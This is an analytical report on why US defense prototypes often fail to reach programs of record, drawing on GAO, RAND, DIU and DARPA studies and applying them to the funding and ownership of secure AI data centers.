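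Research office officials told GAO that they see only the top-line figures in the services' research budgets and generally have less than two weeks to review them. They said commanders had several times asked for a technology that was ready but found that no service had budgeted for it. One example was the Joint Fires Network, which gives commanders a shared picture of targets. It was unclear which service should lead it, so the research office had to run the prototyping itself. The network is now moving to a program of record under the Air Force.

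GAO suggested that Congress consider letting the research office certify the services' research budgets. Each service would send its proposed budget to the office by January 31 of the year before it takes effect. The office would judge whether the budget was adequate, and DOD would have to report to Congress on any inadequate budget. The services objected. The Army expected delays, and the Navy expected a lot of extra work for little benefit, added to a budget process that already takes it 11 months.

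Certification would be a limited power because the office still could not add a prototype to a service's plan, though it might embarrass the service into doing so. Congress has already given this power to other officials, including those who oversee the services' spending on cybersecurity and information technology. GAO could have tested its proposal by examining whether prototypes in those fields reach users more often, but it did not. If an AI security prototype counted as cybersecurity, there would already be a certifying official to appeal to, which is not the case for a new laser weapon.

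Money does not run out for every prototype the research office sponsors. The office reported that 42 of 50 projects in its three prototyping programs transitioned in fiscal 2023, and 11 of 14 in the two programs with results for fiscal 2024. It counts a prototype as a failure if it missed its technical goals or did not inform a service's program, so some of the successes may have contributed only information. In the largest of these programs, the services typically pay at least half of each project's cost, which gives them a reason to plan for the next stage. Over the two years, 19 of that program's 22 projects transitioned, compared with 15 of 19 in a program for which GAO mentions no cost sharing. The difference is too small to show that sharing costs helps.

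### Bridge funds

Bridge funds are meant to pay for a successful prototype until the regular budget can. Among these funds, the largest success DOD claims is the Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies program (APFIT), which began in fiscal 2022. It gives procurement money to products that have finished development, so companies can start making them immediately. Awards range from $10 million to $50 million. Only small businesses and companies with no more than $500 million in defense contracts are eligible.

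In July, DOD announced the last awards for fiscal 2026, which brought the total past $2 billion, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The 24 awards on the public list add up to about $476 million, or $20 million each on average. DOD officials said the program had delivered more than 100 capabilities to troops, but MeriTalk did not report how many of those products a military service later funded from its own budget.

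APFIT is also small relative to the problem. It has averaged about $400 million a year over five fiscal years, while DOD committed more than $16 billion to prototypes through other transaction agreements in fiscal 2024 alone. APFIT does not need to match that sum, because most of those prototypes were not ready for production, but it can fund only a few dozen products a year.

The program would be a poor fit for a secure data center. Its largest award would cover a tiny part of Nevo's estimate for a full-scale facility, and the limit on defense contracts would probably exclude the biggest cloud providers. Because the awards are procurement money, they could not pay for guards or electricity. A component such as a tamper-resistant server module would suit the program better, and so might security software, since the July round included software-only products for the first time. None of the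 24 public awards is obviously for protecting AI systems, though the list leaves out classified projects.

The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, another fund, paid for prototypes meant to serve several services at once. The services complained about it, partly because it competed with their own money. Army officials first understood its money to be additional and described it as "free money", but in fiscal 2024 the research office made clear that it would cut the services' research budgets to offset the money. The Navy complained that the office chose projects that did not match the Navy's priorities. In June 2025 DOD proposed canceling the fund, and a research office official told GAO that it was no longer a priority for senior leaders.

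The Defense Innovation Board has suggested a source of funding that would avoid this dispute. Each service would have an "Oasis Fund" filled with money left unspent at the end of the fiscal year, which the board estimates at more than $15 billion across the services. The money would no longer be tied to a single budget category, so it could pay for whatever a promising product needed next. Congress would have to accept less control over how DOD spent it.

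Even a large bridge fund may only postpone the problem. In *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, Brian Katz of the defense technology company Vannevar argues that companies now face a second valley of death. The first, which he thinks DOD has narrowed, is between a prototype and its first production contract. The second is between yearly purchases worth tens of millions of dollars and a permanent budget line worth $100 million or more.

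Katz gives three reasons why the second is harder to cross. The commanders who use a product rarely control long-term budgets, and the program offices that do control them have existing programs to run. Funding a new budget line means taking money from an existing one. As the decision moves up to service headquarters and Congress, more people can block it and fewer are responsible for the result. He proposes that each service name an official responsible for moving a product into a program of record once it reaches production, and that success in the field trigger a budget review without waiting for the next cycle. Bridge money would come with a deadline for deciding whether to expand, delay or end the product.

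Katz has an interest in the argument, since companies like his would gain from permanent budget lines, and he doesn't count the products that have stalled. He also judges success partly by whether companies grow large, which matters less for security than whether someone uses the product. But other evidence supports his argument. Most of the Defense Innovation Unit's early transitions were not part of a program of record, and nearly half of the products that the Navy's Future Naval Capabilities program handed to acquisition offices failed to deploy. The $25.7 million system was already in the field when it lost its funding in 2021.

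But the first valley has not closed, since many of the Defense Innovation Unit's completed prototypes have not led to a production contract.

For a secure data center, the second valley is likely to be worse than the first. A service can buy a batch of drones once and store them, but a data center needs guards, power and replacement chips every year. Operating money expires after one year, so the data center's owner would have to compete for it again in each budget against older programs.

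## Who must take over a prototype, and why do they often decline?

A military prototype usually needs a program office to take it over, meaning the team that buys a particular kind of system for one of the services and arranges its upkeep. Program offices often decline because each has promised to deliver something at a set cost, by a set date and to a written list of requirements, and a technology that someone else developed can put all three promises at risk. The evidence comes from lasers, drones, aircraft and military software, so applying it to AI security is an extrapolation.

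### What the office risks and what it inherits

Unfinished technology is expensive for the office that accepts it. GAO's *Best Practices* (2006) draws on a review of 52 major weapon programs in which development costs grew by an average of 4.8 percent over the first full estimate when a program started with mature technologies, and by about 35 percent when it did not. The cost of each F/A-22 fighter rose 189 percent, largely because its technology was not ready, and the Air Force cut its planned purchase from 648 aircraft to 183. By the time such problems appear, the researchers who developed the technology have no money at stake and are no longer responsible for the risk.

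Yet 90 percent of the 52 programs had started with immature technology, so program offices are not simply cautious. GAO attributes this to fierce competition for funds, in which programs that promise more speed or lethality get more attention. An ambitious technology can therefore help an office win its budget, but an outside prototype that arrives after the office has its budget brings the same risk without that benefit.

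About a third of the projects that the Navy expected to transition in fiscal 2005 did not, and the Navy gave GAO some specific reasons for the refusals. Some technologies cost too much. In other cases the weapon's requirements had changed, the program office had not budgeted for the handover, or the office thought the new technology too risky compared with the hardware already in production. GAO does not say how many projects each reason affected, but only excessive cost is plainly a fault of the technology.

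Sometimes the program office is willing to take over a prototype but its main contractor is not. Army and Air Force officials told GAO that contractors had chosen their own technologies over government ones that had met every agreed target. The services usually make these agreements before they pick the contractor, so the company that builds the weapon is not committed to them.

An office that accepts a prototype takes on work that the demonstration team never had to do. GAO's *Directed Energy Weapons* (2023) describes a weapon that troops had in the field until problems with its battery and cooling sent it back to the manufacturer in the United States. It had to go back because the internal parts of laser and microwave weapons are delicate and repairs usually require a specialized clean room. Someone also has to write the tactics, train the operators and reassure users who fear that a laser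 might blind them. On a ship, the new owner has to find power, cooling, ventilation and fire suppression for the weapon.

DARPA learned how much support and planning matter from Boomerang, a system that detects sniper fire by sound. It fielded the first version within 60 days of an urgent Army request from Iraq. That version showed that the idea worked, but it did not hold up in the weather and wartime conditions, and the Army could not have maintained it for long. Boomerang II came with spare parts, maintenance staff, training and a more realistic plan for its use. DARPA also alerted the Army's buying offices in advance so that they could evaluate it.

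The new owner also takes the blame for failures. If an agency adopted a prototype security system for its AI servers, one of its officials would have to sign the authorization to operate and would then be accountable for a breach in a system that another office designed.

### How four companies handed technology over

For *Best Practices*, GAO interviewed research and product managers at Boeing, IBM, Motorola and 3M. It found three techniques that helped new technology move from a company's research division to a product line, the unit that makes and sells a product.

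- **Strategic planning.** At least once a year, senior managers compared research projects with what the market was likely to want and ended those that no longer fitted. They also protected the money for early research, so that a product line with more urgent needs could not take it. IBM tightened its planning after losing $8 billion in 1992 and 1993, and from then on it funded only technologies that had market potential and matched a product line.
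- **Gated reviews.** A project had to pass a series of reviews with set criteria, three at 3M and five at Motorola. Both companies wanted a product line to commit itself while the technology was still in development. A project that failed to win a commitment ended or had to prove its worth another way, and Motorola had a special fund to build more prototypes for that purpose. Boeing's commercial aircraft business scored each technology on ten kinds of readiness and handed it over only when all ten were complete.
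- **Tools for the handover.** These were written agreements, relationship managers and measurements of the results. Motorola had four liaisons in its research division and four in its product lines, and their pay depended partly on successful handovers. It also surveyed the product lines twice a year on how well the research division was serving them.

The most important difference between the four companies and DOD was who paid while a technology matured. At the companies, the research division paid for the work and was responsible for it until the product line was confident that the technology would work in its product. Responsibility then shifted gradually to the product line. Like a customer, the product line could turn down any technology that wasn't ready. In DOD, the program office normally pays for this last stage of development, so it takes on both the technical risk and the risk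 of building the product.

GAO recommended that DOD give its researchers some of the prototype money so they could manage the handover themselves. DOD refused, arguing that program offices have the training and discipline to field systems and plan their upkeep. GAO replied that its proposal concerned an earlier step, getting technology from the researchers to the program office. GAO seems right, but DOD's answer identifies a real drawback, since researchers who kept control for longer would have to learn about manufacturing and maintenance, which program offices already know.

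GAO did not compare the four companies with less successful ones, so its study cannot show that the techniques caused their success. The techniques may also work less well in government. A company's researchers and product managers both have reason to cooperate because the company loses sales if it delivers late. GAO acknowledged that DOD has many kinds of customers and weak central authority, and that the military services benefit from starting programs and securing funds for them each year.

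### What a transition agreement can do

In a DOD transition agreement, a prototype's developers and its expected transition partner record what the technology must do and what the partner will do if it succeeds. The agreement typically covers performance targets, the people responsible, and the amount and timing of the partner's funding for the handover. DOD's 2019 prototyping guidebook advised drafting one within the first year of a project and having every affected party sign it. The 2022 edition says only that this should happen as soon as possible.

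In 2006, 146 of the 224 research projects that the military services had identified as candidates for transition (65 percent) had transition agreements. The Navy had the best coverage, with agreements for 90 of its 115 projects, but it also reported that a third of its expected transitions failed. The agreements GAO reviewed generally did not require developers to show how much it would cost to include the technology in a weapon. The companies did ask for this, and 3M said that expensive manufacturing was a major reason its product lines refused a technology.

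The 2023 report on directed energy shows what can happen without an agreement. Directed-energy weapons use lasers or microwaves instead of bullets and missiles. DOD was spending about $1 billion a year on them and had demonstrated or prototyped more than 20 over the previous decade, including lasers that had shot down drones in live tests. GAO reviewed seven efforts across the Army, Navy and Air Force.

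The Air Force developed and tested one anti-drone laser for more than three years before it identified a transition partner to take it over. Officials said they hadn't been sure who the partner should be. In 2021 they settled on an office called PEO Digital, but the laser did not fully match what that office needed. PEO Digital had no money planned for the laser and no agreement to take it, and was considering many other ways to stop drones. The delay also affected testing, because a partner would have identified the laser's eventual users. Without one, the developers looked to "see who was around" to try it out.

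The Army did far more planning. It drafted agreements with the office that would take over its lasers and placed transition staff inside the prototype projects. It also recorded more than 6,200 hours of soldiers' involvement with one system. On another project, a soldier noticed that the designers had aimed a vehicle's laser through the path of its exhaust, which could have distorted the beam. The designers changed the layout before a redesign became expensive.

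But GAO's cases do not show that agreements lead to deployment. When the report came out, the Army had not decided whether any of its lasers would become a program of record. The Navy had no documented agreements for the efforts GAO reviewed, yet sailors had been using eight prototypes of one weapon at sea. The Air Force had a signed plan for an aircraft-mounted laser, but the plan's promise of future funding was not binding. The Air Force later ended the project because of rising costs and technical problems.

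The plan for the airborne laser may have made the design harder to fix. Pilots in a simulation worried that they would have to fly low and steady to use the weapon, which would make them easier to hit. Officials understood the concern but did not change the design, because the transition partner had already set the requirements. An early agreement can make a mistake harder to correct unless the parties revisit it, as DOD's guidebook tells them to.

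GAO chose the seven efforts for variety and did not claim that they represent defense technology as a whole. DOD argued that the Navy needed less paperwork because one office both develops the prototypes and takes them over. By October 2025, the Air Force had shown GAO two agreements for directed-energy projects, and GAO closed its recommendation to the Air Force as implemented. Its recommendation to the Navy was still open because by August the Navy had not produced a promised policy requiring such agreements.

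### Technology that every service wanted another to fund

Finding an owner is harder when several services would benefit from a technology but only one would pay. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2002) studied this problem in the Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration program, which DOD began in 1994 so that troops could try fairly mature prototypes in realistic exercises. GAO reviewed 24 of the program's 99 projects, and 21 had transitioned at least some technology. In 13 of those, a service or agency decided to buy more. In the other eight, users only kept the equipment left over from the demonstration.

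The services were especially reluctant to pay for technologies meant to meet needs shared by more than one service. One project demonstrated software that helped US forces in Korea detect rocket launches and return fire. The Army led the project but declined to buy the software because it was developing something similar. The Navy, the Air Force and the US command in Korea then each acquired their own version. The technology reached users, but DOD lost the chance to have one shared system.

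The Air Force also resisted two uncrewed aircraft that later proved their worth in war. It had shown no interest in the Predator, and nobody appointed a manager for the aircraft's transition. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior military officers, eventually directed the Air Force to take the Predator over from the Army and Navy. The Air Force was also reluctant to fund the Global Hawk, but the aircraft had done well in its demonstration, and the president, the secretary of defense and Congress backed it. A receiving office can therefore be wrong to refuse a prototype, and its superiors can overrule it, though few prototypes get that much attention from senior leaders.

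GAO found that no DOD body had the authority to decide on behalf of all the services. A council of senior officers helped choose which technologies to demonstrate but had no role in deciding what happened to them afterward. GAO recommended that a service get the agreement of the secretary of defense's representative before dropping a useful joint technology. DOD agreed only in part, offering to share more information and consider discussing such cases at quarterly meetings. The Joint Fires Network had the same problem two decades later. A secure data center for several agencies' AI models would also need one agency to pay for a building that protected the others' models.

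Software faced another obstacle because it usually has to fit into a system that someone else already runs. One project tested planning tools for DOD's main command and control system. The transition stalled partly because the tools used a different database program and DOD had not analyzed the security issues of adding them. Another project was more successful. Its software updated the system's existing applications, and its developers already worked well with the system's managers.

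### Prototypes without a sponsor

*Amping Airpower*, a RAND report by Goldfeld, Mayer and colleagues (2024), examined electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, which companies were developing mainly as air taxis. The Air Force had a program to encourage them, but none of its major commands, which set out what the service needs, would sponsor a requirement for one. Some commands liked the long-term prospects but wanted to wait until the aircraft were more mature and could fly farther and carry more.

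Mignano and Mayer (2025) describe a "chicken and egg" problem in *Navigating the Valley of Death*. A command will not sponsor a technology that has not shown its value, but without a sponsor it is hard to arrange the trials that would show it. They suggest starting with a small purchase. An air base could buy or lease a few aircraft for jobs such as security patrols, then use the results to persuade a command. Another possibility is a prototype agreement of the kind the Defense Innovation Unit uses, since a successful one can lead to large-scale production without a sponsoring command.

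These are proposals, and Mignano and Mayer say more evidence is needed on how well such routes work. The RAND study did not find a case in which small purchases of electric aircraft had won over a sponsor. The commands may also have been right to wait. RAND did not recommend buying the aircraft in large numbers and advised the Air Force to scale its program back to a few capable models, according to FLYING's *U.S. Air Force Should Scale Back Investment in eVTOL Tech*. One service's experience with one type of aircraft is weak evidence about other technologies, and the small-purchase route suits only things that can be bought in small units. An agency could try out a few encrypted chips this way, but it could not test a guarded building by buying part of it.

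*Prototyping Using Other Transactions* (Mayer, Arena and colleagues, 2020), an earlier RAND study, reviewed seven Air Force cases involving other transaction agreements (OTAs), which are more flexible than ordinary contracts. Participants said that OTAs let them talk more openly with companies and tailor the terms to each project. But the Air Force had trained its contracting staff mainly to comply with rules, and many were uncomfortable taking the risks that OTAs called for. The study also found that an OTA project may need more contact with users than an ordinary contract does. Because it relies on participants' accounts from a single service and gives no transition rates, the study is more useful for understanding how OTAs make prototypes easier to start than for judging whether anyone adopts them.

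RAND's most recent study of the problem, *Integrating Innovation into U.S. Department of War Requirements Reform* (Mignano, Consaul and colleagues, 2026), covers DOD more broadly. It found that many DOD organizations pursue innovation under different rules and incentives, which leads to duplication and unclear handoffs. It recommends leaving these organizations free to experiment while formally connecting them to the offices that set requirements and buy equipment. Each prototype would come with a standard set of materials, including user feedback, performance data and cost estimates, and would have to meet clear criteria to advance. This plan has not been tested. GAO made a similar recommendation in 2006, which suggests that DOD's difficulty lies in carrying out the advice.

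### What the 2025 reforms change

DOD's Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 is meant to change the incentives of the receiving offices. One of two accompanying orders from the secretary of defense eliminated the joint requirements process, through which DOD had formally approved what new systems must do, and directed the services to simplify their own processes. Clark and Patt, analysts writing for the Hudson Institute think tank, expect future programs to focus on commanders' current problems and have looser requirements. An office with a looser requirement would have more room to accept a prototype such as the Air Force's anti-drone laser, which worked but did not quite match its needs.

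The other order deals more directly with ownership. It turns program executive officers, who oversee groups of related programs, into portfolio acquisition executives who answer for the results of the whole group. Previously, adopting an outside prototype could hurt the program that took it in, even if the service as a whole gained. An executive who answers for all the programs has more reason to accept a delay in one for a better overall result. The change would help less with a technology that falls between portfolios, as a secure AI data center might.

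Clare makes a stronger case for a single owner in *Delegate to Innovate*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. Clare argues that process reforms, culture changes and innovation incubators have all failed, and that leaders should give one subordinate a clearly defined solution and every authority needed to develop, produce and field it. The examples come from successful Cold War projects, so they do not show how often the same approach failed. Still, a single owner would remove the handover, where many of the prototypes in GAO's cases got stuck.

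Earlier reforms give reason for caution. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that DOD struggled to carry out previous changes meant to speed up development, which mostly remained slow and step-by-step. Major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. DOD also has a faster route that should take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. GAO had described the same practice in 2006. DOD accepted GAO's new recommendation that programs on the fast route start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately.

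The way DOD judges its offices may also weaken the reform. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) argues that the budget process pushes programs to seek long-term funding before they know what the military needs. GAO adds that success is too often "measured by activity (money spent), not by outcomes (capability delivered)" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster*). An office judged by its spending gains little by adopting a cheaper prototype from outside. It may also lack the staff to adopt one, since most of the programs in GAO's July assessment reported workforce problems and most were not replacing people who had left.

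## Which factors have predicted adoption when researchers measured them?

The clearest measured predictor of adoption is whether a project received more money during prototype development. Among 58 completed projects at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), 80 percent of those that received more money led to a follow-on contract, compared with 8 percent of the others. But the extra money probably came because a military office already wanted the product, and it arrived too late to help officials decide whether to start a project. The evidence is weaker for factors officials can check beforehand, such as user demand and a well-placed supporter. All this evidence comes from US defense technology in general, since nobody appears to have done a comparable study of AI security prototypes.

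### Fifty-eight DIU projects

The DIU figures come from *An Analysis of the Factors that Correlate with Transition Outcomes* (Schoemaker, 2020), a DIU-sponsored master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Schoemaker used DIU's records and interviewed people who had worked on the projects. He began with 73 completed projects and removed 15 that had not followed DIU's usual process. Of the remaining 58, 19 had transitioned, meaning another DOD office had taken over the product under a contract. That is 33 percent, compared with the 23 percent he cites as DIU's own rate for 2019. Some of the other 39 may also have found a buyer, because the records cover only transitions that DIU helped arrange.

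Schoemaker used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from other facts about each case. He built three models, using what DIU knew when it awarded the contract, what it learned during the work and what it knew at the end. The possible predictors included the project's funding and length, the type of company, the field of technology, the military partner and the number of contract changes. An algorithm picked the most promising combinations. He then removed predictors one at a time until each one left had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a link that strong less than 5 percent of the time.

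Only money and time survived. Projects with more of either were more likely to transition.

| Stage | Predictors left in the model | Pseudo R-squared | Chance the model gave a typical project's actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract award | Initial funding | 0.126 | 58 percent |
| During the work | Planned length, change in funding | 0.204 | 60 percent |
| Completion | Total length, total funding | 0.280 | 63 percent |

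The pseudo R-squared compares each model with a baseline that knows only the overall success rate:

pseudo R² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(baseline)

L is the likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the outcomes that actually occurred. The result is 0 if the model does no better than the baseline and 1 if it predicts every outcome with certainty. Schoemaker read the figures as shares of the variation in outcomes. The last column converts them to probabilities, which are easier to grasp. The baseline would give a typical project's actual outcome a 53 percent chance (the geometric mean across all 58 projects). On the day of the award, an official using the model would therefore predict outcomes only slightly better than one who knew only that about a third of projects succeed.

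Even these modest results may be too favorable. Schoemaker used the same 58 projects to choose the predictors and to test them, and a model chosen that way usually does worse on new projects. The planned length of a project was also barely statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.049.

### What the extra money means

A simpler comparison gives a much more striking result than the regressions.

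| | Transitioned | Did not transition | Transition rate | Odds of transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received more money during the work | 16 | 4 | 80 percent | 16 to 4 |
| Received none | 3 | 35 | 8 percent | 3 to 35 |

Projects that received more money were about ten times as likely to transition, with 16 of 20 doing so compared with 3 of the 38 that received less. Their odds of transition were about 47 times as high, but this odds ratio is very rough because only four of the better-funded projects failed to transition and only three of the others succeeded. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to about 230, so the link is almost certainly real but its size is uncertain.

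The extra money may have helped some projects succeed by paying for a missing feature or another round of tests. But it is at least as likely that a partner's decision to buy led to the extra money. DIU typically builds prototypes with its military partners' money, so a partner that had decided to buy a product had good reason to pay for more work on it while arranging the production contract. Good early test results could also have led to both the extra money and the contract. One person Schoemaker interviewed called money "a proxy for commitment", and another thought partners who wanted a product badly enough would find the money.

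Two details in the thesis support this reading. First, the amount of DIU's own money in a project did not predict transition, as one might expect if the partner's interest was what mattered. Second, whether a project received additional money predicts the outcome better than how much money it had. A model using only that fact would have a pseudo R-squared of about 0.44, compared with 0.28 for Schoemaker's model of completed projects, which used total funding and length. If the money mattered mainly for what it bought, the amount should have predicted the outcome better.

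Schoemaker did not compare the dates of the extra payments with the dates on which partners decided to buy, so his data cannot show which came first. The data also don't establish that DIU could raise its transition rate to 80 percent by giving every project more money, since most of the 38 projects that received no extra money probably had no partner eager to spend it.

### Factors that did not predict transition

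Adoption did not differ detectably by the company's size, whether it was new to defense work, the field of technology, which military service or agency was the partner, or how often DIU changed the contract.

These results are only weak evidence that the factors don't matter. A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have at least ten successes for each predictor, so 19 successes could support about two. Schoemaker had well over a dozen to try, since he treated each service and each field of technology separately. The predictor for whether a large company shared the cost had a p-value of 0.99 in an early version of a model, and a value that close to 1 often means there were too few such projects to estimate any effect. The higher transition rate of DIU's cyber portfolio in later years also suggests that the field of technology matters.

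Schoemaker also concluded that technology caused only about 15 percent of failures, but his counts do not agree. With 58 projects and 19 transitions, there should be 39 failures, yet he applies the 15 percent to 30 projects that did not transition. Elsewhere he gives the figure as 15.5 percent, which matches 9 out of 58. Most likely, 9 projects failed for technical reasons and 30 for other reasons, and he divided the 9 by all 58 projects instead of by the 39 failures. Technology would then account for 23 percent of failures.

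Even if 23 percent of the failed projects had technical problems, about three-quarters had other problems. But DIU looks for products that already work in the commercial market, so it probably has fewer technical failures than a program building something new. A pilot data center meant to resist attacks by the most capable states would be a harder engineering problem than adapting a commercial drone.

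### Nine projects in more detail

Schoemaker then examined nine of the projects more closely, choosing some that fitted his model and others that did not. He interviewed a project manager or someone else close to each one.

| Project | More money during the work | Committed partner | Champion at the right level | When the team planned the transition | Transitioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone for defense against other drones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before the award | Yes |
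| Underwater explosive disposal | No | Yes | Yes | Before the award | Yes |
| Cyber intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early in the work | Yes |
| Tracking objects in space | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early in the work | Yes |
| Drone testing technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early in the work | No |
| AI for decision-making | No | No | Partly | Late | No |
| Moving and analyzing large datasets | Yes | No | No | Late | No |
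| Cyber risk analysis | No | No | No | Late | No |
| Net for capturing drones | Yes | No | No | Late | No |

A champion is someone in the partner organization who argues for the project and finds money for it. A champion's rank could be too low or too high. The champions of the cyber risk project were contractors who supported the office's leaders and had no power to allocate money. A general had asked for the AI project, but nobody on the staff was committed to doing the work. The space project's champion was a mid-level leader who could pay for the prototype and had time for it.

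The two drone defense projects come closest to a controlled comparison, because both began with the same people in the same program office. The drone quickly went into production. The net stalled after the chief engineer and the project manager left, and according to the person interviewed, the rest of the office barely knew the project existed. The net had also missed its development deadlines, so the departures may not have been the only cause.

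Of the nine projects, the cyber risk project most resembles a failed security prototype. The office that asked for it had not consulted the people who would run and use it, and the office in charge of the work was "actively against and undermining the project, or at best indifferent". DIU awarded the contract six months late, and by then the partners who had started the project had left their jobs. A security tool may be especially likely to lack support if the office that worries about an attack is not the one that has to use the tool.

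The drone testing project failed even though it had money, a committed partner and a champion. The team had not prototyped what production required, so DOD could not award a production contract without a new competition.

In the cyber intelligence project, several organizations tried two competing products, so when the main partner chose one, the other still had interested users. The dataset and cyber risk projects each depended on one partner and ended when that partner decided not to continue.

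In eight of the nine cases, the partner's commitment, the champion and the timing of the plan all matched the outcome. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the people interviewed already knew how each project had ended. Schoemaker recognized the problem and checked their answers against project files, but files show a late contract more reliably than they show whether a champion was the right person. A manager whose project failed may also find it easier to blame a partner's lack of commitment than a weak product.

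Schoemaker recommended that DIU write a review at the end of every project, since his thesis appeared to be the only documented review of the cases he studied. He also proposed questions for DIU to ask before starting a project, such as whether the partner had budgeted for production, when key people would rotate to other jobs, and which contracting office had agreed to take over. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether asking these questions improves results.

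### DARPA and the four factors

DARPA takes on riskier research than DIU, and measuring its results has proved even harder. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covered the 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, but could not reliably report how many had transitioned because DARPA defined and assessed its outcomes inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes one program that appeared in the records as "follow-on development" but that GAO counted as a failure to transition because its funding had ended.

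GAO examined a random sample of ten DARPA programs and identified four factors that had helped them transition. The two most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when a program started. The other two, active collaboration with possible transition partners and success in meeting clearly defined technical goals, became visible only later.

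Ten programs are too few to show how much each factor matters. The second factor may also be specific to DARPA, which can follow one program with another in the same field. Still, it suggests that a series of demonstrations is more promising than a single one for a technology outside an agency's usual interests, as a secure AI data center might be.

GAO found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and left it to program managers, who received little training in it. The agency's regular reviews did not consistently assess how a program would reach users. GAO recommended that DARPA assess this in its existing reviews, give its managers more training, and publish more technical data from finished programs. DOD partly agreed with the first two recommendations and rejected the third, but by 2018 GAO had closed all three as not implemented.

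DOD explained its decision on reviews by saying that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a program, and that since 2013 a dedicated office had helped managers with their plans and recorded each program's final status. DARPA later moved this support to a team that reported directly to the director. On training, DOD argued that help tailored to each program suited managers who would stay for only a few years. DOD also did not want to require DARPA to use particular public databases, including one that was still experimental.

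The stronger argument for DARPA's approach is that the agency exists to pursue high-risk programs, which seldom win early support. For that reason, the Defense Science Board, which advises DOD, warned in 1999 against requiring a military service to endorse or fund a DARPA program at the outset. Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), a study that DARPA paid for, quotes the warning. Such a requirement would have excluded the AR-15, the predecessor of the M-16 rifle. The Army's chief of staff had already rejected it when DARPA bought 1,000 for about $500,000 to test in Vietnam. The tests helped persuade the Army, although the secretary of defense also had to intervene.

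This is a good argument against requiring every program to show early demand before it starts, but a less convincing reason to refuse GAO's recommendations. Those would still have let DARPA start programs that nobody had asked for. DARPA would only have had to review, at meetings it already held, how each program might reach users. The Potomac Institute, which was sympathetic to DARPA, had also found in 2001 that transition plans were uneven and that new managers received little training in transition.

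### Following failures as well as successes

Most usefully, the Potomac Institute followed every program it could identify that DARPA had started around fiscal year 1991, including the failures. By 2001, 12 of the 18 (67 percent) had transitioned, compared with the quarter or so the Institute had expected. It also counted adoption into a major weapon still in development as a transition, so the 67 percent may include programs that had not been deployed.

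Programs designed from the start to put a technology into existing military systems did best, with four successes out of five. Each of those four had a champion, either DARPA's program manager or a contractor. Three of the four consortia, in which companies shared the costs with the government, succeeded, as did five of the other nine programs. These groups are far too small for a reliable comparison, and the consortia may have chosen safer projects because companies were risking their own money.

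Three of the six programs that had not transitioned had no clear objective, no written transition plan and little interest from the services. An official could have noticed these problems early. Another program succeeded technically, cutting the cost of a diamond material for cooling electronics from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. But the services would have had to re-engineer existing systems to use it, and overheating was not a serious enough problem for them to pay for that. A company running AI models might respond the same way to a security component that worked well but required redesigning its servers.

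Chance also played a part. DARPA's new director ended a program for software-controlled military radios 30 months early, and the Army and Air Force hesitated to take it over. At a retirement ceremony, the program manager mentioned it to someone from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, who became interested. DOD later built a radio program for all the services around the technology. The Navy, which had never contributed any money, was the first to buy it. Nobody could have predicted that conversation, but it happened because the manager was still promoting the radios.

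The study also does not show that demonstrating a prototype improves a technology's chances of adoption. Nearly all of the DARPA products known to have transitioned had gone through a prototype demonstration, and 11 of the 12 successes from 1991 had reached at least technology readiness level 6. But the Institute did not compare the maturity of successes and failures, and it noted that the failed programs may have produced prototypes as well.

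### Other evidence on demonstrations

*Crossing the Technology Adoption Chasm* (Coughlan, Dew and Gates, 2008) examined DOD's Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations, which included the Predator, and found four main factors linked to transition: uncertainty about whether the benefits would outweigh the costs, commitment from management, a champion, and expectations that the technology would transfer. Management commitment and a champion also stand out in Schoemaker's cases. Expected transfer is a less useful predictor, because people may expect a transfer only when they already know that a buyer is interested.

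Coughlan and his colleagues add a factor that the DIU and DARPA studies mostly leave out. Some technologies become more valuable as more organizations use them, or are useful only with other equipment and support, so each potential user has a reason to wait for the others. Secure AI hardware could have this problem, since a chip maker has little reason to support a protective feature that only one data center uses.

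DOD has had opportunities to collect better evidence. GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015) examined a program that had received more than $1.3 billion since fiscal year 2011 to move new technologies into military systems. GAO recommended that DOD set a goal for how many projects should transition, and identify and apply the factors that lead to success. Schoemaker reports that the program claimed a transition rate of 50 percent, but without a comparison of the successes and failures, that figure is little help in choosing the next project.

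### Which factors an official can check in advance

The table below groups the factors into funding, ownership and incentives. "Moderate" means that at least two studies of different projects point the same way, and "weak" means a single small study or a few cases. There is no strong evidence that any of the factors causes adoption, because nobody has changed one in some projects and compared the results with projects where it stayed the same.

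| | Factor | Strength of evidence | Visible before the prototype starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Funding** | More money during the work | Strong as a sign, weak as a cause: 80 percent transitioned with it, 8 percent without | No |
| | Larger initial funding | Weak: one regression with a pseudo R-squared of 0.126 | Yes |
| | Longer planned duration | Weak: the same 58 projects, and only just significant | Yes |
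| | Partner pays part of the cost | Weak: only slightly better results in the DOD research office program that shared costs | Yes |
| | Money available for production | Weak: matched the outcome in eight of nine DIU cases | Partly, if the partner has already budgeted for it |
| **Ownership** | Committed transition partner | Moderate: DIU cases and GAO's ten DARPA programs | Partly, since commitment can fade |
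| | Champion who can direct money | Moderate: DIU cases, DARPA programs and joint demonstrations | Yes, though the champion may leave |
| | Stable staff | Moderate: DIU cases and interviews about DARPA | Partly, since rotation dates are often known |
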